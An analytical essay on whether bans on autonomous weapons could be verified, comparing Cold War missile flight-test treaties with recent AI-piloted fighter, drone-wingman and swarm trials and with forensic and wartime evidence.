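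Dodge and Hochberg are right that arms control based on counting and capping weapons doesn't work for software. The history they rely on is less convincing. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, but they also say that other governments knew about the violations and did nothing, which was a failure of enforcement. According to Coe and Vaynman, British and French officials thought the inspections in Germany had worked while they lasted. The Soviet Union did break some agreements, but the United States also spent years using poor yield estimates to accuse it of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit. Export controls have verification problems too. Dodge and Hochberg describe an alleged fraud in Singapore over the destination of servers with restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through cloud services.

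Unverified agreements are common. Tefera and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 in a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight, not even reports by the parties or a procedure for raising concerns. Governments have thus been willing to sign such agreements, though this count does not measure whether they complied.

Arms control without formal verification has a mixed record. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes its violation as notorious. The ban on blinding lasers has held so far, although it defines the banned lasers by what they are designed to do and sets no limit on their power. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions require states to be open about destroying their stocks but do not provide for formal inspections.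 Lamberth and Scharre count them among the successes and conclude that restraint usually lasts when a weapon is not especially valuable.

Later events support that conclusion. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine made mines look useful again, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine ban. But they gave formal notice, so other countries had some warning even though the treaty has no inspectors. Military value does not explain every case, since many officers doubted that biological weapons were useful and the Soviet Union secretly built them anyway.

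How strictly a treaty is verified depends on more than how dangerous the weapons are. *Trust but Quantify*, by Miars, Riley and colleagues, scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of checks and how much inspectors could see. The START I treaty on long-range nuclear weapons scored 59 and the INF Treaty 54, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose themselves, but their explanation is plausible. The two superpowers had equal reason to demand tough inspections of each other, which is rarely true of large groups of states. States also don't always use the powers they negotiate. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, but as of 2025 nobody had ever held one.

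An unverified ban on autonomous targeting would probably fall somewhere between these cases. It could give engineers, officers and allied governments a reason to object, and damage the reputation of a state caught breaking it. But such promises are weakest when armies value what they are giving up, and many armies value autonomy. They also depend on reciprocity. A study of 48 wars between states, which Lamberth and Scharre cite, found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too. An army that cannot tell whether its enemy is using autonomous targeting may assume that it is and do the same.

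### The Geneva talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty with 128 parties. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by 2026. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting those negotiations. Halfway through the conference week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

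When the conference ended on 21 November, states had agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but had made no commitment to binding rules, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) says that at about two in the morning on the final night, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three the text said "elaborate" and left them out. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the ABC News article also reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States.

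Verification barely comes up in either account. The dispute was about whether to have binding rules at all, so even a perfect way of detecting autonomous targeting would probably not have saved the proposal. Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop these weapons, and a reliable detector might even have given them another reason to refuse.

Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate elsewhere. Tefera and colleagues recommend the process that produced the ban on cluster munitions. Willing states set a two-year deadline and allowed votes, so no single government had a veto. That ban gained 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions since. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way would probably start without the states developing the most advanced ones.

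## Missile flight tests as a closer comparison

A missile test resembles a drone trial more than a nuclear explosion does. Missile tests are mostly legal, so observers learn very little from detection alone. They also want to know how far the missile can fly, how much it can carry and how many targets it can hit, and the answers depend partly on equipment inside it. The United States and the Soviet Union still built arms treaties around flight tests, partly by agreeing to make the tests easier to interpret.

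### What a flight test reveals

Infrared satellites detect a missile's hot exhaust soon after launch and show where the missile took off and roughly how long its engines burned. Radars can then track and count the objects that come down, and show whether they are heading for one point or several. The distance from launch to impact is the range flown in the test, but the missile may be able to fly further, since the testers could have given it less fuel or a heavier dummy payload.

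Telemetry is the data that a missile transmits or records during a test. The missile's designers need this data because the missile rarely survives the flight, but foreign antennas can often pick up the radio signals too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, telemetry reveals a missile's launch weight, how long its fuel burned, and how many times it manoeuvred to release re-entry vehicles, the heat-shielded bodies that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. It also reveals the throw-weight, which is the combined weight of the re-entry vehicles, the mechanism that releases them and any decoys.

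Acceleration is especially useful because it depends on mass. An engine with thrust F gives a mass m an acceleration of

a = F/m

Suppose the release mechanism has a small engine with a thrust of 2,000 newtons, and its acceleration rises from 2.0 to 2.5 metres per second squared after it releases a re-entry vehicle. Its mass has fallen from 1,000 to 800 kilograms, so the re-entry vehicle weighed 200 kilograms. An analyst who doesn't know the thrust can still work out that a fifth of the mass has gone.

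### Multiple warheads, 1968 to 1970

In August 1968 the United States began testing missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to attack several separate targets. The New Zealand Press Association's *Multiple-Warhead Missile Tests* reported on 11 August that the Pentagon had publicly announced two launches for later that week. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) dates the first MIRV test to 16 August. By June 1969 the Air Force had flown seven MIRV tests of its Minuteman missile and scheduled 21 more for the following year.

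American intelligence expected to detect Soviet tests of the same kind, but not to tell a deployed MIRV missile from an ordinary one. Supporters of arms control therefore wanted to stop the tests. One senator argued in the Congressional Record in 1969 that each country could monitor a test ban on its own, but that counting the warheads inside a missile would require detailed inspections. Officials took the same view in *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (1970), a State Department memo written shortly before the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) resumed.

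The officials wanted a ban that went well beyond MIRVs. It would have covered tests of all multiple re-entry vehicles, manoeuvrable ones and some decoys, and both sides would have had to announce permitted launches and keep them to agreed ranges. These extra rules would have made violations easier to identify. But General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected that a moratorium would halt routine tests of the Polaris A3, an existing submarine missile. Its three warheads could not be aimed separately, but an observer might have confused its tests with prohibited ones.

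By 1969, American analysts were already having trouble identifying what Soviet missile tests involved. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon*, Laird (1969) reported that the Soviet Union was testing its large SS-9 missile with three re-entry vehicles. Analysts disagreed about whether the three could be aimed separately, and later evidence suggested that they could not. In *Proposal for a Moratorium on Certain Strategic Weapons Systems*, Wheeler (1969) accepted that the United States could detect full-range MIRV tests if the Soviet Union kept to its usual methods, but he was less confident about other methods.

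Still, the tests came reasonably close to meeting the three conditions for a workable ban. Designers needed them, outsiders could detect them, and a broad enough rule would have made most violations recognisable. The ban failed mainly for political reasons. In April 1970 the United States offered to ban testing and deployment, but not production, and demanded on-site inspections. The Soviet Union refused inspections and offered to ban production and deployment, but not testing. Kieninger argues from American records that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger demanded inspections because they expected the Soviets to refuse.

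The Soviet Union also had a good reason to keep testing. State Department officials believed that the United States had already tested enough to deploy MIRVs with confidence, so a ban would have frozen the American lead. The United States began deploying MIRVs in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in 1974. Kieninger calls the American policy a self-defeating mistake, and the large Soviet build-up that followed supports this view. But nobody knows whether the Soviet leaders would have accepted a serious offer.

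### Counting by what has flown

The two governments later also used flight tests to count MIRV missiles without looking inside them. The SALT II treaty, signed in June 1979, limited the number of these missiles. Under the treaty, one test with two or more independently targetable re-entry vehicles put every missile of that type in the MIRV category, even if some carried only one warhead (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*).

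Tests also set the maximum number of warheads, since a missile type could not carry more re-entry vehicles than it had carried in tests up to May 1979. The negotiators counted every manoeuvre to aim and release a re-entry vehicle, even if the missile released nothing, so that neither side could practise releasing extra warheads without carrying them.

The treaty's rules for cruise missiles, which fly like small aircraft, came close to regulating drones. If a cruise missile flew more than 600 kilometres in a test, its whole type counted as long-range. If either side had tested or deployed a type of pilotless aircraft to deliver weapons, all aircraft of that type counted as weapons. Unarmed pilotless aircraft were exempt only if they looked different from armed ones. Both sides also promised not to convert the unarmed ones into long-range cruise missiles.

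Similar aircraft with different jobs needed "functionally related observable differences", visible features that showed whether an aircraft could perform a particular mission, such as a heavy bomber's. A missing bomb bay would count, but not a painted stripe, which doesn't affect what the aircraft can do. The Soviet Union promised to add such differences within six months to 31 tankers that were the same type of aircraft as one of its bombers.

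The treaty set a weaker standard for existing heavy bombers. Those that carried long-range cruise missiles only had to look different from those that did not. The US Air Force later added a curved fairing to its missile-carrying B-52Gs, where the wings met the body, so that Soviet satellites could recognise them. But a bomber without the fairing could still carry the missiles. A functional difference is better evidence because the owner has to rebuild the aircraft to cheat.

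SALT II was less successful with telemetry. Each side could encrypt its signals unless this impeded verification, but the treaty did not list the data that verification required, so in practice the side conducting the test decided what it could encrypt. This mattered in the dispute over the Soviet SS-25. The treaty allowed each side one new type of land-based intercontinental missile, and a missile counted as new if, for instance, its length or throw-weight differed from an older type's by more than 5 per cent. The Soviet Union called the SS-25 a modernised older missile, while the United States considered it a second new type. Satellites can help measure a missile's length, but throw-weight is hard to establish without readable telemetry. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, President Reagan cited both the SS-25 and encryption among his reasons for abandoning the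 treaty's limits in 1986.

### Tapes within fifty days

The START I treaty of 1991 closed most of this gap. It required each side to broadcast all the measurements made aboard a missile during a test. It also banned encryption, jamming, narrow radio beams that foreign antennas would miss, and, with few exceptions, storing the data in a capsule for later recovery.

A raw signal is of little use to someone who doesn't know how the engineers arranged the data in it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, the side that tested a missile had 50 days to hand over tapes of the signal and explain how to decode it. It also had to provide an acceleration profile for each stage of the missile and for the release mechanism. Each side had to demonstrate its playback equipment and let the other buy it.

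The two sides could encrypt certain data in up to two tests a year of one existing missile type, but never data about how its stages or release mechanism worked. They also didn't have to explain signals broadcast from the re-entry vehicles. Forging a tape would have been risky, since the other side could compare it with its own recording of the broadcast.

START I is good evidence that states can make a test signature clearer by agreement. However, its telemetry data were valuable because the treaty limited throw-weight and used tests to help set the number of warheads counted for each missile type. New START, signed in 2010, did neither, and the US defense secretary said that the United States did not need Russian telemetry to verify it. Russia resisted sharing, arguing that it would give away more because it was developing new missiles while the United States was only occasionally testing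 old ones. The two countries settled on exchanging telemetry from up to five launches a year each. Under the treaty annex published by the Defense Department, each side could hide the signal however it liked on launches it did not intend to share.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia stopped sharing telemetry when it suspended its participation in New START in early 2023, and the United States stopped sharing its own in response. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. No treaty now requires either country to share telemetry or leave it unencrypted.

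### Two legal tests and one banned missile

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. But it allowed a state to test a missile of that range from a fixed launcher on land if the state planned to deploy it on ships or aircraft. The United States accused Russia of abusing this exception to develop the 9M729 cruise missile.

In November 2018, Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, set out the case that Russia had violated the INF Treaty (*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*). He said Russia began testing the missile in the late 2000s and finished by 2015. Russia first flew it well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could look legal by itself, but together they allowed Russia to develop a missile that could fly a prohibited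 distance from a mobile ground launcher. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) explains that a missile tested to the longer range broke the treaty as soon as Russia put it on such a launcher.

The accusation therefore depended on showing that the same missile had flown in both sets of tests, which was difficult because Russia was testing similar, permitted cruise missiles at the same site. Coats thought Russia had counted on the permitted tests for cover. Tracking the flights was probably not enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) notes that the United States gave Russia the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved and Russia's own designation for the launcher's chassis. Radar could not have supplied the company names or the designation. American officials also considered motive. The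 Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* quotes a government report that cites Russia's earlier "anti-INF" overtures and its failure to explain the tests.

Russia denied any violation and, according to Coats, kept asking how the United States had detected one. It acknowledged the missile only after an American official publicly named it in November 2017, and then said its range was legal. The United States never published its tracking data, so the public had to take much of the case on trust. NATO governments endorsed the accusation in December 2018, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

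Baker found that the strongest nuclear monitoring systems had detected every known attempt at a serious violation, including the development of a banned missile, the 9M729. But detection did not stop Russia from deploying it. The United States declared a violation in 2014, and Russia had deployed several battalions by late 2018. The outcome was poor by Nitze's standard of a timely response.

### Hypersonic and anti-satellite tests

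More recent proposals would restrict tests of hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. The physicist Mark Gubrud argued for a test ban in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2015. Long-range hypersonic gliders suit a test ban in some respects, because developers need full flights to see how the vehicle withstands the heat, and satellites can detect the rocket launch that starts each flight. A ban would still have to distinguish the gliders from returning spacecraft and from ballistic missiles with manoeuvrable re-entry vehicles. No ban followed, and Russia and China have since deployed hypersonic missiles while the United States has continued its own tests. The chance to ban tests before anyone had learned enough from them has largely passed, as it had with MIRVs.

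Governments have made more progress on anti-satellite tests. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The United States pledged in April 2022 not to carry out such destructive tests, and that December the UN General Assembly called on all states to do the same, by 155 votes to 9. By late 2023, 37 states had made the pledge, which is voluntary and involves no inspections. Russia, China and India, the only countries besides the United States that have destroyed satellites with missiles, had not.

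Outsiders can easily recognise a violation, because the debris stays in orbit where several countries' radars can track it. But the pledge does more to limit the harm from tests than to limit the weapon itself. A state can still practise by aiming at an empty point in space, or by intercepting a ballistic missile. In 2008 the United States shot down a failing satellite with a modified missile-defence interceptor.

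### Range, payload and software

| Feature | Evidence in a missile test | Does it carry over to autonomous vehicles? |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Flight path, launch and impact points | Yes, if the vehicle is large enough to track |
| Payload | Size, acceleration, telemetry | Largely |
| Weapon release | Manoeuvres and separating objects | Yes, if somebody is watching |
| Choice of target | Not needed for these treaties | No |

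An uncrewed jet needs fuel to fly far and lift to carry bombs, so its size and test flights limit what its owner can plausibly claim about it. SALT II's rule about pilotless aircraft could also apply to such drones. If observers saw one drone of a type drop a bomb, every drone of that type would count as armed.

The missile treaties hardly covered software. A ballistic missile's crew normally loads its targets before launch, so inspectors had no reason to ask whether a person or a program had chosen them. The treaties also did not limit accuracy, which depends partly on guidance software. They could limit MIRVs because a missile needs a physical mechanism to aim each re-entry vehicle, and others can observe that mechanism's manoeuvres. A drone can choose its own target without any such visible step.

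Counting by type would not solve this problem. Suppose a leak or confession proved that one drone had selected its own target in a trial. Its owner could copy the software to any other drone with a suitable camera and processor, so a strict rule would have to count all those drones as autonomous, including many that pilots fly by remote control.

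## What field trials of autonomous weapons reveal

Observers who cannot recognise an autonomous drone by its type might still notice the trials its developers need. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) based part of their case for a treaty on this idea in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that wants autonomous weapons banned. They accepted that an army might make a remotely controlled weapon autonomous with a software switch, and that nobody could prove a program had no autonomous mode. But they argued that a militarily powerful autonomous weapon would probably need extensive testing under autonomous control, which a state would find hard to conceal. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, expected national intelligence services to discover any banned activity large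 enough to be a strategic threat.

The claim could fail if developers don't need to test with the software fully in control, if outsiders don't see the trials, or if outsiders see them but don't recognise what they are. Gubrud and Altmann had few cases to examine in 2013, because nobody had yet flown a fighter under the control of machine-learning software. Several air forces have now done so.

### A fighter with a pilot on board

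The best-documented case is the X-62A, the modified F-16 that flew the first AI dogfights against a human pilot. It first flew under machine-learning control in early December 2022, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA, the agency behind the project, announced this two months later in *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The aircraft had made 21 test flights by September 2023, in three periods. Engineers reprogrammed its AI agents almost daily, according to *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, published by the defence news site TWZ. The dogfights took place that September, and the Pentagon disclosed them the following April (DefenseScoop, 2024).

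In a second series of tests in April 2026, an AI agent used data from an infrared sensor in a pod on the X-62A to steer the aircraft towards a T-38 training jet. Lockheed Martin (2026), which makes the pod, reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler, 2026) says that engineers at the same time tested another company's AI agent and rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. The Air Force revealed all this only on 4 August, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026).

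A foreign satellite could have photographed the X-62A on the ground at Edwards, perhaps with the pod attached. With luck, another sensor might have tracked two jets in mock combat, but mock combat is routine at a fighter test base, and only the software was unusual. The X-62A always carried safety pilots who could switch the AI off. According to Edwards Air Force Base, they never had to during the dogfights, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, a little more than a second apart. A human pilot flew the same passes in the opposing F-16, so the speed would not have shown that an AI was flying the X-62A.

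An aircraft with a safety pilot aboard is the hardest case for an outside observer, because it looks the same whether the pilot or software is flying it. Gubrud thought it reasonable to infer autonomy when a vehicle has neither a cockpit nor a radio link to an operator. He added that a vehicle with these features could still be autonomous. The X-62A is an example, since it has a cockpit and a safety pilot but can be flown by software.

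Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, the Swedish company Saab made three flights with an AI agent, Centaur, from the German company Helsing, using a standard Gripen E fighter rather than an experimental aircraft. On the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D with a human pilot. The engineers varied the starting distance and speed, and sometimes cut off the data from the command system. Saab (2025) announced the flights on 11 June and pointed out that such trials are not confined to military test sites. Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* (2025) places them in Swedish civil airspace, so an observer could not have relied on their location to identify them.

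Work began only six months before the first flight, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). Centaur gained most of its experience in simulation, where Helsing says it could gain the equivalent of about 50 years of a pilot's flying in a few hours.

The trials took place over the Baltic Sea, where Russian radars could plausibly have followed them. The radars would have shown two Gripens practising long-range interception with the support of a radar aircraft, which is ordinary training for the Swedish air force. Published accounts disagree about who was flying. Saab says that the aircraft handed control to Centaur, which carried out the manoeuvres and told the pilot when to fire. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* (2025) says that a pilot followed Centaur's commands and that the first two flights used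 a simulator. The simulator may have supplied an imaginary opponent. Still, a specialist publication with access to the companies' own account reached a different conclusion about who was at the controls, so a radar operator in Kaliningrad had little chance of working it out.

### Drone wingmen over the Mojave

The US Air Force calls its drone wingmen collaborative combat aircraft. They have no cockpit, so an observer can tell that nobody aboard is flying them. It is much harder to tell whether somebody elsewhere is making the decisions.

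Anduril's version, the YFQ-44A, began flight tests in October 2025. Losey (2025), in *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*, reports that the company stressed its "semiautonomous" piloting from the start. On 24 February 2026 the aircraft flew a series of test manoeuvres under Hivemind, a program from Shield AI. It then switched in mid-air to Anduril's own program, Lattice, and repeated the test points before landing. *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that an Air Force official revealed the switch at a conference, and quotes an officer who described this kind of software as "essentially the pilot in the seat". Somebody watching from outside would have had no reason to suspect the switch.

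In July the YFQ-44A fired its first missile. *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) describes how the software received a target's position, an operator ordered the attack and the aircraft fired. The target was simulated, so even a perfect radar would have shown the missile but no target.

Trials became more ambitious in the autumn. In October an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). By 10 November several drones had flown in formation and practised long-range air combat under Hivemind (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). Later that month General Atomics' YFQ-42A also fired a missile. The YFQ-42A can carry its weapons in an internal bay, whereas the YFQ-44A carries them under its wings, where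 they are visible to cameras. The Air Force wants at least 500 drones of these first types by 2032 (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*).

Gubrud and Altmann were right that such a weapon would need extensive testing. The American programme has been flying for more than a year, and no air force could hide 500 jets for long. But they also expected developers to need trials under full autonomous control, and the programme suggests that developers could avoid such trials. The U.S. Air Force says in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that only a human may decide to release a weapon. After that decision, the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence by itself within limits that the pilot sets.

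A state that wanted to break a ban could therefore test nearly everything in permitted trials. It could let the software find, track and rank targets while an operator approved each attack, and record the software's proposals. The targets that the operator refused would show many of the software's mistakes. The state could then make approval automatic and check that change on a bench. Russia seems to have developed its 9M729 missile in a similar way, through tests that each looked legal. A cautious army might still want a few trials without an operator, but these would be much easier to hide than a large programme.

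Developers can also test autonomy software in one aircraft and use it in another. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* describes a common standard meant to let the software run on different companies' drones. The Air Force is also converting ordinary F-16s for autonomy tests, so some software for an uncrewed fighter may first fly in a jet built for a pilot.

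Other countries have reached the same stage. In December 2025 a Turkish Kızılelma drone fired a missile at a target drone, and an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat shot one down. Officials said the humans in the Australian trial gave high-level commands. According to Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera*, Boeing and the Australian government have not released the full control scheme, the data links or the chain of sensors used just before launch. A radar could have recorded the missile and the destroyed target, but the public still does not know how much of the attack the software handled.

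### Two hundred drones on Chinese television

On 20 January 2026, Chinese state television reported that the army's National University of Defense Technology had tested a swarm of more than 200 drones controlled by a single soldier. According to a summary of the report by Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) in *PLA Watch*, the drones took off in large numbers within a short time, and algorithms divided the work among them and switched them between reconnaissance, diversion and attack.

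CETC, a state-owned electronics group, makes a similar claim about a swarm of 96 drones. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) quotes its engineers as saying that the drones can complete a mission together "even with zero signal". According to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*, one vehicle launches 48 drones, and a separate command vehicle can manage two such loads.

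A satellite can photograph these vehicles, and a radar close enough might count the drones, but neither can show how many people were giving orders or whether the drones were responding to events or following a script. State television has an interest in making the army look advanced, so the figure of one soldier calls for some caution. The launcher appeared at an air show in 2024, so the vehicles are real, but that is only evidence of how many drones China can launch together, not of which decisions the drones make.

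The table separates what foreign sensors might have recorded in each trial from what the developers had to tell.

| Trial | What a satellite or radar might have recorded | What the developer's announcement added |
|---|---|---|
| X-62A dogfights, September 2023 | Two F-16s in mock combat | Software was flying one of them |
| Gripen E, May–June 2025 | Fighters practising interception | Centaur took part |
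| Chinese swarm, reported January 2026 | Launch vehicles, perhaps the number of drones | One soldier was in charge |
| YFQ-44A, February 2026 | An uncrewed jet repeating its manoeuvres | The software changed in mid-flight |
| X-62A intercepts, April 2026 | A fighter approaching a training jet | Software was steering by a live sensor |
| YFQ-44A, July 2026 | A missile launch | An operator ordered it, at a simulated target |

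The last column contains all the information needed to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. Gubrud and Altmann's claim therefore holds up fairly well on visibility, at least for large aircraft, but badly on identification. The Pentagon kept the 2023 dogfights out of the news for seven months, and nobody outside seems to have announced them first. Foreign intelligence services may have known more, but probably from people or documents rather than from observing the flights.

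### Signs that a machine is deciding

Without access to the software, analysts would have to look for behaviour that a human operator could hardly produce. The most obvious sign would be a large number of vehicles per operator. If 200 drones struck 200 separate targets within two minutes, one person approving each attack in turn would have 0.6 seconds for each, too little for a real decision. But an observer would have to know that there was only one operator, and a hundred more could be in a building far away. A single operator might also have assigned a fixed target to each drone before take-off.

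Coordination alone is even weaker evidence of an autonomous weapon. China Military's *Drone light show marking 77th founding anniversary of PLA Air Force* (2026) reports that 2,000 drones lit up the sky over Zhuhai on 1 November 2026 to celebrate the anniversary. Drones in such shows normally fly precomputed routes and make no decisions of their own. Software for managing real swarms may also have civilian users. Liang's *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (2026) says that the Hongshan system, due on display from 7 December, can connect both military and civilian vehicles.

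A better physical argument is based on reaction time. A geostationary communications satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometres above the equator. If a remote pilot controls a drone through one, the drone's video travels up to the satellite and down to the pilot, and the pilot's command makes the same trip back. A radio signal takes about 0.48 seconds to cover that distance, which is at least 144,000 kilometres. The pilot needs perhaps another 0.2 seconds to react. If a drone on such a link responds to an unexpected event in 0.3 seconds, it is therefore reacting by itself.

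This shows that software is steering, but not that it has chosen a target. Automatic reactions have been common in aircraft for years, and many American F-16s have a system that takes over and pulls up when the jet is about to hit the ground. Lockheed Martin has also tested software on the X-62A that evades incoming missiles, which Army Recognition says leaves very little time to decide. Few people would object to a drone that dodges by itself. An analyst would also need to know exactly when the drone's sensors detected the unexpected event, and the owner could add a short delay to hide the software's speed.

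A drone that finds and hits a moving vehicle while an army jams every frequency around it may still be under human control. Both sides in Ukraine have flown large numbers of drones that trail a thin optical fibre, sometimes for 20 kilometres or more. These drones give off no radio signal, yet a person steers them all the way to the target. A drone that appears to have no radio link may also be attacking a fixed position from a stored map, as cruise missiles have done for decades, or using a narrow beam that the listener misses.

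A radio link is also poor evidence that a weapon is not autonomous. Test ranges usually require a link to an experimental aircraft so that safety officers can stop it. A peacetime trial of a fully autonomous weapon would therefore probably have a normal radio link.

Satellites can photograph the tracking cameras, antennas and rows of target vehicles on a test range. The cameras and antennas indicate only that engineers want measurements, as they do in almost any weapon trial. But if a range crew mixed tanks with buses and moved them all between flights, the crew would probably be testing how well the vehicles could be told apart. The test could be of a targeting program, but it could also be of a new camera, a camouflage net or a class of trainee drone pilots.

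Several signs together would be stronger evidence than one, but by less than it first appears, because they tend to occur together in weapons that a ban might permit. An American drone wingman that waits for a human order before firing may share its operator with other drones, react faster than a person, keep flying when its link fails and train on a range full of instruments. An observer who saw all these signs would have good evidence of advanced automation but would still not know whether a human had chosen the target.

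### Processors in the wreckage

Investigators can examine the computer inside a captured drone. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, published an analysis of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that HUR said could search for and select targets on its own. The drone contained a Chinese minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin, a module that the American company Nvidia sells for robots and other machines that interpret camera images. It had only one satellite-navigation module, and HUR thought the drone probably navigated by comparing images from its camera with stored pictures of the ground. Ukrainian specialists had earlier found an older Nvidia module in the Lancet, another Russian attack drone.

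Ukraine had a reason to publicise foreign parts in Russian weapons, because it wanted tighter export controls. The parts are hard to dispute, but they show only what a drone could do. In July 2025 the American company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits. The small computer in each kit keeps a drone on a target that an operator has picked, even if jamming cuts the link. A program that picked the target itself could run on much the same hardware. Most public information about software in Ukrainian drones comes from suppliers' announcements like this, and much less comes from Russian examinations of wreckage.

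To learn how a drone chose its target, investigators need its memory. It might contain a list of the objects the drone's model can recognise, or a flight log showing whether an operator's command came before the attack. Engineers could also run the recovered model on test images to see what it would attack. This evidence is far more direct than anything from a satellite. However, the owner can encrypt the memory or have the drone erase it before impact. A drone that works as intended also destroys itself when it explodes, so the drones investigators recover tend to be ones that failed.

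American analysts expected China's first nuclear device, exploded in 1964, to contain plutonium. The debris showed that the Chinese had used enriched uranium, which changed the American view of China's programme. China could not have kept this evidence out of the air, but a drone may leave no readable program behind, and even if analysts recover a complete copy, a software update can soon make it out of date.

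The more serious difference is that drone wreckage reaches investigators only after the weapon has been used in war, whereas debris from the 1949 Soviet test warned the United States of a weapon the Soviet Union had not yet used against anyone. Wreckage can help to assign blame, and perhaps to build a defence, but it comes too late for a limit on development.

### The front line as a test range

Armies also learn from these attacks, so combat can take the place of trials. Blanchard, a SIPRI researcher, writes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that autonomous weapons cause casualties every day in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The article names no particular weapon, and the claim depends heavily on how autonomy is defined. A drone that only tracks a target chosen by an operator would not usually count as autonomous. Whether or not the weapons meet the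 definition, developers on both sides can send a new version to the front, study the video and correct the software. They can also see how it performs against the enemy's jamming, decoys and camouflage, which a test range can only imitate.

A limit on trials would not stop this unless it also covered use in war, and a country fighting for survival would be the least likely to respect it. Countries outside the war could also learn from it. In July 2025 Brave1, a Ukrainian government organisation for defence technology, invited foreign companies to send weapons for testing at the front. The companies would train Ukrainian users online and receive reports on how the weapons had performed. A firm from a country that banned such trials at home could get test results this way, unless the ban also applied to the firm's work abroad.

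Developers can also learn from weapons that are not autonomous. The founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian system that collects video from drone crews, told Reuters in December 2024 that it had gathered two million hours of battlefield footage since 2022. Nearly all of it came from drones with human pilots, and developers can use it to train a program to recognise tanks and trenches. Even a strict ban on autonomous trials would not stop them from collecting and using such footage.

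A limit on drone trials would most restrict countries at peace. Countries that had recently fought a war could keep using their combat records, much as the United States still uses data from its old nuclear tests. China, which has not fought a major war since 1979, would have good reason to object. Nuclear test bans never had this weakness, because no state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and designers could get their data only from tests.

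Wartime testing therefore removes most of what a limit on trials of cheap attack drones could achieve. Armies lose thousands of these drones anyway, and a faulty one costs little. An uncrewed fighter is riskier to test in combat because it costs millions of dollars and its wreckage could let the enemy examine its software. Few wars involve an opposing air force to practise against. Air forces will probably keep doing most of their early testing of such aircraft at home, where other countries can at least photograph them on the runway.

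## Agreed measures that could make trials and attacks checkable

States could agree to announce trials and invite observers, let inspectors examine a weapon's software and chips, or keep records that later show whether a person ordered an attack. All of these measures need the owner's cooperation, so they are better suited to a state that wants to prove its good behaviour than to one that wants to hide something.

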